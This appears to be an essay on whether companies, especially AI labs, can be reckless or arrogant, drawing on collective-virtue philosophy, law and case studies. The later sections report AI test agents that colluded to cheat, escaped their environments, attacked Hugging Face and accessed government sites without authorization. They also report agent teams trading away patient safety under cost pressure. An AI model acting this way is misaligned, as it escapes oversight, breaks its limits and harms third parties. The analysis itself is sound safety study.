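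This requirement matters for AI companies because many of them are young. A lab that has launched only two models may have a bad procedure without yet having a bad routine, and it would deserve less blame than a lab that had rushed ten launches and seen no bad consequences each time.

### Corporate emotions

Full vice, on the Aristotelian view that Collins follows, includes bad emotions as well as bad conduct. Emotions are usually thought to combine judgements and desires with a felt quality, which is what it is like to be angry or ashamed. Collins thinks a company can have the equivalent of judgements and desires, which show in how it tends to behave and what it rewards and punishes. The felt quality is harder to account for, and she describes three options without choosing between them. Björnsson and Hess, in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, hold that we can morally assess a company's emotions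 even if they lack this felt quality. Others think companies feel nothing, but that we can assess what their members feel as members. The third option is to treat what members feel while doing their jobs as something the company feels.

De Rooij illustrates the first option with Bryce Huebner's example of a ship's crew. Fear represents a danger and prepares us to deal with it. When there are signs that the ship may run aground, the crew monitors the situation more closely and sends engineers to where they might be needed. The crew as a whole then has a state that does what fear does, even though everyone is following protocol and perhaps nobody is afraid. The crew can also overreact, for example by sending everyone to the engine room over a minor fault and leaving the rest of the ship unattended.

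By the same reasoning, an AI company would be complacent if alarming test results never changed its schedule or staffing. The crew example is less convincing as an account of how a company could feel something, because calling the crew alert would explain its behaviour just as well as calling it afraid. The options that rely on members' feelings do better on this point, but they don't help with a company whose members all have the right feelings. If vice requires someone to actually have a bad feeling, a company of decent people can have at most an incomplete vice.

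### Imitating a person's vices

Collins lists what makes up a company's character, and Baddorf and McKay explain why any of it should count as virtue or vice. According to their theory, imitationism, collectives can have vices because they can have reasonably broad and stable dispositions that imitate the vices of individuals in function and content.

A collective's disposition imitates a virtue or vice in function if it plays the same role in the collective, or a very similar one, as the virtue or vice does in a person. Bravery helps a person work out what to do in danger and then do it, and a fire brigade may have a disposition that does this for the brigade.

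Content is what a mental state is about, as fear is about a danger. Baddorf and McKay think some virtues require it. Courage involves an attitude towards danger as well as fearless behaviour, and compassion involves concern for other people. They doubt that collectives have minds, and so doubt that collectives literally have beliefs and desires. But something can have content without having a mind, as written sentences do. They suggest that the Biden administration's official stance on immigration probably had the same content as a set of beliefs that one person could hold. Attributing such states to groups also helps us understand what they do. For example, the Roman Catholic Church's opposition to birth control explains some of its behaviour.

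Some philosophers tie content closely to consciousness, which companies presumably lack. Baddorf and McKay reply that most of these philosophers allow states without consciousness to have content derivatively. The written sentence "All men are mortal", for example, has the same content as the thought. A subconscious racial bias may also have its content derivatively, and that content can be part of what makes the bias vicious. A company's states could have content in this way too.

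Imitationism requires more of a company than functionalism about virtue does. On a functionalist view, a company has a virtue if it has something that plays the right role, which would make collective virtue fairly easy to establish. Baddorf and McKay do not rely on that view, because they think conscious feeling may be an essential part of some human virtues, such as compassion. If so, a company's compassion is a somewhat different trait with the same name. They even allow for "alien" collective virtues that barely resemble any human virtue. Presumably there could also be alien vices, such as a tendency to lose the lessons of every accident as staff leave.

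Their main example of collective vice comes from Kendy Hess's *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)*. The employees of a company called ACME are committed to protecting the environment. ACME decides to produce steel additives, and one employee asks three departments for proposals. A second picks one and modifies it slightly to reduce costs. Four others modify it in turn, to improve the handling of materials, make the process more efficient, reduce workers' exposure, and use chemicals that are available nationally. A seventh cuts costs again. Each change is harmless and reasonable within its own limited area, but the new production line continuously discharges pollution into a local river.

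Hess uses the case to argue that some moral responsibility belongs irreducibly to groups. Baddorf and McKay conclude from it that ACME is environmentally careless, because its decision-making does not seem to account for less obvious environmental effects. Each employee may have had too little knowledge and time to notice the problem.

One might object that ACME's disposition is too fragile to be a vice, since there might have been no pollution if the seventh employee had left the plan alone. Baddorf and McKay answer that we could imagine a more sensitive environment, in which almost anything ACME was likely to do would cause damage, but this mostly changes the example rather than defending it. Their comparison with careless drivers, who do not crash on most trips, is a better reply. ACME is careless even when its plans would not pollute, because it has no way of checking them.

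ACME imitates how a careless person functions more clearly than it imitates the content of any attitude. It seems to have no state about the river, but neither does a kitchen knife. Unlike the knife, ACME has states about costs, materials and workers' safety, and it changes its plans in response to them. It is careless because it takes many things into account but not the river.

Recklessness also requires the company to have some state that represents the risk. A test report could be such a state for Dunmore if it recorded that testing was incomplete and the people deciding on launches were supposed to take it into account. Dunmore could then count as aware of the danger even though nobody mentioned it at the meeting. This avoids the awkward result of the joint commitment account, on which the employees' silence cleared Dunmore of recklessness.

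### Cordell's dilemma

Cordell (2017) argues in *Group Virtues* that traits of this sort are not really virtues or vices. A collective virtue must be distinct from the virtues of the group's members but the same kind of thing as an individual virtue. A mountain rescue team's courage fails the first test if it is just the courage that each rescuer shows as a member of the team. The cruelty of the sea fails the second because it is only a metaphor.

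Cordell develops the problem with Donald Beggs's example of a quilting group of elderly middle-class women. The group could raise money for an expensive hospice just outside town, which would help people much like its members. Instead, perhaps influenced by celebrities wearing red ribbons at the Oscars, it decides to help people with AIDS in the inner city. This goes well, and over time it becomes a normal part of what the group does. Beggs says the group now has the virtue of "radical tolerance", although none of the women has acquired it herself.

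A person who has a virtue can normally reflect on its value. Jane may decide that tolerance is worth cultivating, or she may simply approve of how she acted. People may also recognize some of their traits as vices and try to get rid of them. If virtue requires this capacity, the quilting group's tolerance is not a virtue. Practices cannot evaluate anything, and on Beggs's account the group's tolerance does not depend on its members valuing tolerance.

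If virtue does not require reflection, Beggs could adopt Driver's view that a trait is a virtue if it tends to have good effects, as radical tolerance probably does. But Cordell argues that the group would then no longer need to be an agent. People outside it could foster its useful habits, or economic and political conditions could produce them without anyone intending it. A character trait, unlike a tic or a compulsion, disposes an agent to act for certain reasons, and a feature can be useful without doing that.

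Defenders of collective virtue must therefore accept either that virtue requires reflective capacities that groups lack, or that a group's supposed virtues are merely useful features of its design. A similar dilemma applies to vice, with harmful features in place of useful ones.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* supports a similar conclusion about voting. It reports an empirical test of the discursive dilemma that found no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory of combining judgements bears on how to design institutions, not on whether groups have minds. On this reading, Dunmore's review panel does not itself favour the launch. Only its three members have opinions, and Dunmore might do well to change the rule by which they vote.

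Baddorf and McKay think both sides of Cordell's dilemma can be answered. Even if collectives cannot reflect, they may still have partly agential virtues. Baddorf and McKay imagine a spectrum from merely useful qualities, such as a knife's sharpness, to fully human virtues. A company's traits could be much closer to the human end, because the company has states that work like beliefs and desires and have similar content. We also respond to these traits as we do to virtues and vices, for instance by feeling ashamed of belonging to a vicious organization.

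They also suggest that collectives may be able to reflect after all, because when some members reflect on the value of a collective's virtue, their reflection might count as the collective's own. The collective would then use its members' minds without having a mind of its own. The collective would not be redundant either, because its virtue would also depend on other people and on things like bylaws and computer systems.

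The second of these replies suits companies better than quilting groups. A company can commission a review of its own safety culture, discuss the findings at board level and change how it promotes people as a result. Cordell could answer that only the directors reflected, but they did so on the company's behalf, using information it had gathered, and the company changed its conduct because of their conclusions. De Rooij's account also supports this reply. On that account, a company is responsive to a value if its decision-makers use the value as a standard for pursuing some proposals and dropping others, which is closer to acting for a reason than to having a tic.

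Cordell's argument that the group agent is redundant also seems to prove too much. Parents can instil honesty in a child who never chose it, and the honesty is still the child's. Similarly, a regulator might make a company cautious by imposing rules, and the caution could become the company's own once it shaped decisions the regulator never saw. But Cordell is right that good effects alone are not enough, since a lab that releases models slowly only because its computers keep failing isn't cautious.

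Cordell proposes distinguishing a group's structural features from the virtues and vices that individuals have as members, and studying how the two interact. In his example, someone accuses a group of sexism. We would want to know which rules and conventions are sexist, whether they are older than the current members, and who maintains, resists or ignores them. Cordell fears that calling the group itself sexist would blur these distinctions and make the sexism harder to get rid of.

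If Cordell is right, an AI company is never literally reckless beyond the recklessness of its members in their roles. ACME, where all the employees care about the environment, would have a badly designed process but no vice. Disdain for ACME would be misplaced, and people who lived by the river might have nobody to blame for the pollution. Much of the practical criticism would still apply, however. Cordell could still say that ACME needs someone to check finished plans for their effect on the river, and he could predict more pollution if it doesn't appoint anyone. His questions about the sexist group are also worth asking about a company that does have a vice, since we can know that it is reckless without knowing which rule to change first.

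### AI agents among the parts

An AI company can give its AI agents work that employees used to do, such as writing code or sorting test results. Those agents might then be among the parts that make up the company's character. One theme of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop held by the Institute for Ethics in AI in Oxford in July 2025, was whether AI systems could be members of group agents.

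*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that AI systems are only the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of an organization. They increase what its human members can do, but all the responsibility stays with the humans. Other papers treat AI systems and companies as more alike. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that group agency can be interpreted as a special case of artificial intelligence. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that both companies and AI systems can in principle have free will, but that free will alone is not enough for moral responsibility.

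AI agents can affect a company's character without being members of the company. Suppose Dunmore sorts its test results with an AI agent that tends to mark borderline results as passes. This leniency is a trait of one of Dunmore's role-bearers if the agent counts as a member, and a feature of Dunmore's procedures if the agent is only a tool. Either way, Dunmore is more likely to release unsafe models. Baddorf and McKay can accept both descriptions, since they already count computer systems among the things that can help make up a collective virtue.

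It matters more whether Dunmore would be culpable for what it then did. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, discusses groups with both human and AI members. We generally think agents are culpable only if they have some grasp of moral matters, which is why we don't think a dog is morally guilty when it dirties the carpet. A company gets its moral grasp from its human members. Many recent authors think current AI systems have none to contribute, but a company that replaces some of its staff with AI agents can still get it from the people who remain.

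However, Storrs-Fox argues that a company is culpable for an action only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that action, which requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. If no human at Dunmore has a suitable role in judging the borderline results or approving the launches, Dunmore may not be culpable for the launches. On Storrs-Fox's view, Dunmore's human employees may not form a group agent that we could blame instead, just as the left-handed people in a company usually don't, because they have no goals or actions apart from the larger group. Dunmore could then have a dangerous disposition that is open to criticism without being culpable for the launches that result. The managers who gave the agent its job might still be to blame for leaving people out.

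## How a company of careful people can be reckless

A company with a dangerous disposition is reckless only if it is aware of the danger. The best-known legal definition of recklessness comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law that the American Law Institute issued in 1962. Under the code, a person acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

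It is hard to say whether a company is aware of a risk, because its employees know different things. Suppose a haulage firm's dispatcher knows that a road is icy, its mechanic knows that a lorry has worn tyres, and the driver who sets off knows neither. Nobody at the firm knows how dangerous the trip is, and it is not obvious whether the firm itself does.

### How a company can know

An American appeal court gave one answer in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that in a single visit by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no report. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another,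 the bank knew both. The appeal court approved the instruction because companies divide up both duties and knowledge among their employees. Under this "collective knowledge" doctrine, the haulage firm knows about both the ice and the tyres.

Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that courts have hardly ever used the collective knowledge doctrine to find a guilty state of mind in a company when no single employee had one. The Bank of New England case included evidence that the bank was indifferent to its reporting duty. In 2010 another appeal court, in a case against the contractor SAIC, refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge by pooling what separate employees knew. The statute covered reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge, so the ruling bears directly on recklessness.

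Pooling is also doubtful on philosophical grounds. A driver who knows about both the ice and the tyres will normally conclude that the trip is dangerous. When one person knows about the ice and another knows about the tyres, neither draws that conclusion, so neither consciously disregards the danger. Pooling would also make any large company aware of almost every risk it runs, since somebody there usually knows each relevant fact.

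Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar, argues in her model of "systems intentionality" that a company's systems, including its policies and practices, reveal what it intends and knows. Some systems make sense only on the assumption that certain things are true. For example, a firm that designs a nine-step cancellation process and tests which version most customers abandon can't plausibly claim it didn't know the process was hard to finish.

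An Australian case suggests how this could work for risk. In 2024 the country's High Court upheld a finding that a training college had acted unconscionably. The college had removed two enrolment checks that helped protect people from going into debt for courses that did not suit them. A company that removes a safeguard usually knows what the safeguard was for. But at least one senior executive at the college also knew of the danger, so the case does not settle what to do when no individual knows.

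Bant's approach also needs some limit, because a system can have effects that nobody has noticed. Dunmore's three-reviewer vote favoured launching no matter who sat on the panel, but that alone doesn't show that Dunmore knew this. The evidence that a company knew is much stronger when it keeps a system after someone has explained what the system does.

Much of this argument is unnecessary for frontier AI companies because they publish the risks they see, as OpenAI did in the launch reports that David Robinson oversaw. When a company approves and publishes a description of a risk, we can conclude that it knows about the risk without pooling its employees' private knowledge.

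Published warnings can still be too general. A company can warn that AI might escape human control without noticing that the agents in this week's test can reach the internet. Publishing a risk also doesn't show that taking it is justified. Companies have an incentive to publish less, because doing so makes their recklessness harder to prove. The law can reduce this incentive by punishing negligence too, so that a company gains less by not looking for risks.

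### Seven small risks

Suppose Dunmore reforms. It now finishes every test before a launch, and seven teams each watch one kind of risk, such as leaks of private data, misuse by hackers, or agents that exceed their instructions. A team may approve a launch only if its area adds no more than a 1% chance of a serious incident. Before each launch, every team carefully and honestly estimates that chance at 0.5% and approves.

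If the seven risks are independent, the chance that a launch causes no serious incident is 0.995 to the power of seven, or about 96.6%. The chance of at least one incident is therefore about 3.4% for one launch and about 34% over twelve.

| | One launch | Twelve launches |
|---|---|---|
| One team, at 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Seven teams, each at 0.5% | 3.4% | 34% |
| Seven teams, each at the 1% limit | 6.8% | 57% |

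Twelve launches is not many for a frontier AI company. Robinson worked on twelve in three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Dunmore would have to lower each team's limit to about 0.14% to keep a launch's total risk below 1%.

These figures assume that the seven kinds of incident are independent. If a single flaw caused all seven, they would always occur together, and the risk per launch would be only 0.5%. But the true figure could also be higher than 3.4%, because some dangers come from combinations that no team examines. A model might be slightly too persistent and slightly too good at hacking, and neither the team checking for persistence nor the team checking for hacking would object. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of industrial disasters to AI and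 emphasizes that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

A company can overestimate its combined safeguards by assuming that they fail independently. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten, and they do fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same rushed schedule has weakened all of them, the figure could be much closer to one in ten. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations that multiply small probabilities like these and then ignore the risk because the result is so low.

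Whether Dunmore is reckless depends partly on whether it is aware of the 3.4%. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, it knows the seven figures, but nobody has added them up. Dunmore is a little like ACME, whose employees polluted a river through a series of individually harmless changes, except that Dunmore's employees have measured the parts. On Bant's approach, a policy with a limit for every team and none for the launch is evidence of what Dunmore attends to. At the first launch, the missing limit looks like an oversight, and so like negligence. If an employee then circulates the sum and managers keep the policy anyway, Dunmore is aware of the risk.

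The company would be reckless only if the risk were unjustified, which depends on what counts as a serious incident. A one-in-three chance of a day's outage over twelve launches might be justified for a useful product, but the same chance of an attack on a hospital's computers would not be. The people in the seven teams could be equally careful in both cases.

### Standards that slip

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Kroll and colleagues point out that some people in the many teams at NASA and its contractors already knew about the danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), written after a long study of the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's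 lives to keep to the schedule.

NASA's engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When they found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they investigated, concluded that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and accepted the damage. Vaughan found that this sequence kept recurring. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next, so damage that would once have counted as a failure came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The people involved were mostly following NASA's rules.

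On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' original advice. The risk had come to seem normal, and knowledge of it was also divided among different people.

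If Vaughan is right, most of these people sincerely thought the risk was acceptable. NASA could still have been reckless rather than just negligent, because on a common reading of the Model Penal Code, reckless people must be aware of a risk but need not think it unjustifiable. NASA had recorded the erosion and formally accepted it. Careful people can therefore make a reckless organization if it knows of a risk and, in good faith, badly misjudges whether to take it. One could reply that NASA was aware only of the much smaller risk that its engineers had estimated.

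A run of safe launches is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance that all 24 went well. At Dunmore, the chance that twelve launches all pass without a serious incident is about two in three, and by then someone will probably have suggested that the limits are too strict.

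Relaxing after a success isn't always a mistake, since each safe launch is some evidence that the risk is low. A company that lowers its estimate of the risk may be learning. But if it raises the amount of risk it will accept only because nothing has gone wrong, it is doing what Vaughan described.

Past success is even weaker evidence when the product changes. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. AI companies face this problem at nearly every launch, because a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. A clean record with weaker models may be little evidence that a model is safe when it can work unsupervised for a day.

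### Responsibility that nobody holds

The seven teams at Dunmore each had a clear duty. In other cases, several people share a duty and each leaves it to the others. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students overheard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

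Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the same thing in AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, so that the agents had to choose. In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

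Teams of the three most affected models caught far fewer cases than a single agent did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. For two less capable models, it was about 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability.

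To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to analyse the records of each run. They checked whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, discovered that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, working alone raised the share of cases caught by about 24 percentage points on average. Adjusting for the three behaviours removed 84% of this advantage, and the remaining 4 points or so were not statistically significant. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

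Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The best results came from appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements helped without making agents test more, apparently by making them more cautious in their own parts.

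The experiment separates character from organization more cleanly than a study of people could. Every team member was a copy of the same model, which had behaved more safely alone, so one bad member can't explain the team's worse conduct. This supports the view that a group can have a fault its individual members lack. The result also applies fairly directly to AI companies that give their own safety work to teams of agents.

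The finding carries over to people only in part. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, which gives the agents a reason to stay within an assigned task that a human engineer may not have. A human engineer can also mention a worry at lunch or lie awake over it. On the other hand, people have careers to protect and colleagues they don't want to annoy, which may make them quieter than the agents were. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models, on tasks where acting safely always meant giving something up. Together with Darley and Latané's results, it makes it plausible that splitting up work makes human teams less careful too, but its percentages can't be used to estimate the size of that effect. Appointing a safety lead also may not work as well among people, who may resent or ignore one.

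### The agents that left their test environments

The incidents of summer 2026 help show how knowledge of a risk can be spread through a real AI company. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models instead hacked the systems around the test, escaped, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack did limited immediate harm. Hugging Face reported it to the police before knowing where it had come from.

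Outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, later examined the records. Jackson and Ford (2026) summarize the researchers' findings in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a message board to cheat on the test together. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which aimed to steal the answers. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

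OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, another team found evidence of the activity after an automatic security warning. On 5 July, an outage on the message board set off a security incident. The attack on Hugging Face came on 11 July, and OpenAI took about a week more to work out what was happening.

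Under the collective knowledge doctrine, OpenAI knew by early July that its agents were communicating and going online against its rules. It is much less clear whether it knew they might attack another company. The events are consistent with a risk divided among teams that each saw a fragment of it. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the people who saw the early signs were busy and judged them minor. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what each team told the others and who, if anyone, was responsible for connecting the reports.

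OpenAI and the outside researchers both published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers, among other things, hard tasks that gave agents no safe way out and how far the company's safeguards extended to internal tests. The disclosure had gaps, as Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to Jackson and Ford, OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days, let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and did not give them access to the model behind most of the agents. The earliest warning came in May, before that period. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting outsiders at all and say it may have had legitimate reasons for the limits.

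Other companies had problems similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic reported that its agents had escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported. If the same thing happens at every company, we may learn more from it about the technology or the industry than about the character of any one firm.

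A charge of vice depends more on what happened after the first incident than on the incident itself. By September OpenAI had disclosed further cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather sensational Chinese retelling of Robinson's essay, reports that OpenAI's defences failed again after it had strengthened them. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and two and a half hours passed before a person ended the training run. If that account is accurate, OpenAI's ability to notice problems had improved faster than its ability to act on them.

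### Trial and error

Robinson thinks these failures follow from how OpenAI works. In a passage of his essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he described what the company calls "iterative deployment" as trial and error, in which it looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He objected that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as AI systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to plan more like nuclear power plants do. According to the Chinese retelling, he also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down.

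His argument does not depend on anyone becoming less careful. If Dunmore's risk stayed at 3.4% per launch but the damage from an incident doubled each time, the expected damage from the twelfth launch would be 2,048 times that from the first. A method that was reasonable for a chatbot could become reckless even if neither the method nor the people using it changed. Robinson's argument also bears on awareness, because a company that chooses to learn from failures must expect some to happen.

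Constantin reports that OpenAI responded by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the particular failures Robinson named, but they don't quite answer his complaint about the method, since he says the company has always strengthened safeguards after something goes wrong.

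There is a serious case for the method, however. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's version of it in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If it is right, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and gradual release also gives society time to adapt. On this view, keeping models secret for years would look cautious but be reckless, because the company would have no experience of how people misuse them and might then release something far more powerful all at once.

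OpenAI now thinks it held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 because its outlook was more mistaken then. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that its new position subtly favours releasing a model unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did release GPT-2 in stages over several months, so the case could also be an example of careful gradual release. Brundage's point matters because companies that release models gradually can apply very different standards of proof. One company might release a model when it has good evidence that the model is safe, and another whenever nobody can prove that it isn't, and both could call this iterative deployment.

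Learning by trial and error is a good policy when a company notices its errors quickly, can survive them, and does not impose them on people who never agreed to take part. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did badly on the first and third conditions. Most of the agents also ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, so the benefits it claims for gradual release, such as giving society time to adapt, can't justify the risk.

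The best evidence against calling OpenAI reckless is its decision on 28 September to hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and the other of whether it reported its actions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is commercially valuable. The week before, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models.

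This is roughly the reverse of what happened with Challenger. Staff raised a worry, it reached the people who decide, and OpenAI gave up a launch it had planned for the following month. A company that always ships on schedule would not have done that. The tests also looked for the same kind of fault that had caused trouble over the summer, so OpenAI seems to have learned something from that trouble.

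But one decision is not enough to establish a disposition, and neither is one escape. OpenAI held Astra back after months of bad publicity, and announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Holding back a model when nobody outside was watching would be stronger evidence. Robinson published his essay only days after the decision, which evidently did not change his mind.

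The two sets of evidence may also concern different parts of the company's work. Astra shows OpenAI being careful about what it sells, while the Hugging Face attack came from a test it was running in-house. Products and internal tests could involve different teams, rules and habits, and a company can easily be cautious with one and reckless with the other. Customers see only the products, so they may be the last to learn of recklessness in internal tests.

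## How a company becomes arrogant and stops learning from warnings

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Noticing a danger does little good unless those who see it can get others to act, and in some companies they usually can't. If they fail because the company overrates its own judgement and discounts correction, the company is arrogant.

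A company can become arrogant and stop learning from warnings even if nobody at the top is arrogant. For example, a modest chief executive may never hear bad news because her managers filter it out.

Suppose one in ten of Dunmore's launches has a serious fault, and an engineer always spots it. Her warning has to go through four managers, each of whom passes on 80% of such warnings, so about 41% reach the directors. When the directors hear nothing about a launch, there is still about a 6% chance that it has a serious fault. Now suppose the managers learn that warnings annoy people, and each passes on only 40%. Fewer than 3% of warnings then reach the directors, and a launch they hear nothing about has a 9.8% chance of a serious fault, barely below the 10% for all launches. The directors can now infer almost nothing from a lack of warnings, but a year without any may well persuade them that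 their engineers are excellent.

### Institutional epistemic vice

In later work, Fricker defines an institutional epistemic vice as a culpable lapse either in an institution's collective motives and goals as an inquirer or in how it carries them out. Kidd (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions*, illustrates both kinds of lapse with two government departments that keep publishing inaccurate information about their own work. One has outdated systems and no clear rules about what counts as accurate. In the other, a newly elected party wants to hide embarrassing facts. Kidd notes that a vice of performance is easier to establish, because we need only show that the institution reliably does badly, but that a charge about motives captures more of what is wrong.

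Fricker's example of bad performance is a school that fails to replace its online homework system, so pupils get no homework. Ten years later, in her description, the staff still value sharing information but have grown lazy and keep failing to do it. A school that has neglected something for ten years doesn't seem to value it much, though, since we usually judge what an organization values by what it spends time and money on. In that case the school is still at fault, but for its motives rather than its performance.

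The word "culpable" excludes failures that an institution could not have helped. Cassam asks only that a vice deserve criticism, and Fricker (2023), in *Institutionalized Testimonial Injustices*, leaves open whether a vice must be culpable. She also describes another way an institution's values can go wrong, when it wants a particular outcome so much that this distorts how people assess the evidence. Her example is police interrogation in the United States, where officers in every state may legally lie to adult suspects to get a confession. She argues that the standard methods lead officers to give too little credit to some of what a suspect says and too much to other statements, above all confessions.

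An AI company could treat its own tests similarly. Suppose its engineers rerun every safety test that a model fails, but never one that it passes. A dangerous model that fails a test 70% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Even if each rerun had a plausible technical reason, such as a bug in the test, the company would still end up believing what it wanted to.

A company can become arrogant and stop learning from warnings without anyone intending it. Holroyd (2020), in *Implicit bias and epistemic vice*, argues that a group can become closed-minded through negligence. In one example, twelve fair-minded jurors set no rules for their discussion. A few of them dominate it, assuming that the others will speak up if they disagree, and the jury reaches a prejudiced verdict. Holroyd concludes that a group has a vice to the extent that it is disposed to behave in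 the way characteristic of that vice, even if its members have never jointly committed to anything bad.

This fits arrogance in one respect, since hardly any company commits itself to ignoring advice. But an overworked company also ignores advice, whereas an arrogant one has time to listen and thinks it doesn't need to.

### Having the facts without drawing the conclusion

Fricker uses the term "inferential inertia" for failing to think through the implications of new information because of prejudice, according to UMBC's *When Being Believed Is Not Enough* (2020), which announced a lecture she was due to give in Baltimore. She planned to discuss epistemic injustice through the campaigning of the sculptor Doris Salcedo and the Network of Women Victims and Professionals in Colombia. The lecture's title suggests that this vice, unlike the more familiar one of disbelieving people, can occur even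 when the speaker is believed. For example, an official might believe everything a woman says about an attack and still never consider what it means for the other women in her town.

*Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* discusses a case close to this. Duwayne Brooks was with Stephen Lawrence when he was attacked, and knew where the attackers had last been. The Macpherson report found that officers did not follow up his information energetically, and that nobody suggested taking him along to search the area. Fricker uses the case to illustrate testimonial injustice, in which prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker too little credit. Nobody seems to have accepted that Brooks was telling the truth, but the officers didn't need to be sure he was to see that his information was worth a search.

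A company may not be prejudiced against its own engineers in the ordinary sense, but it could have a similar attitude if managers came to see the safety staff as people who always worry and treated each new warning as a sign of temperament instead of evidence. Without that attitude, a company that fails to draw the obvious conclusion from a warning may just be slow or disorganized. Fricker's term would not strictly apply in that case, although the company would still have wasted the warning.

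### The Home Office and the Windrush generation

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, had the facts it needed to foresee the Windrush scandal. People who had settled in Britain from the Caribbean and other parts of the Commonwealth before 1973 had a legal right to stay, but the government had given many of them no papers to prove it. From 2012, ministers tried to create a "hostile environment" for illegal immigrants, and new laws made employers, landlords and others check people's papers. As a result, some of these legal residents lost their jobs and homes, and officials detained some and removed others from the country.

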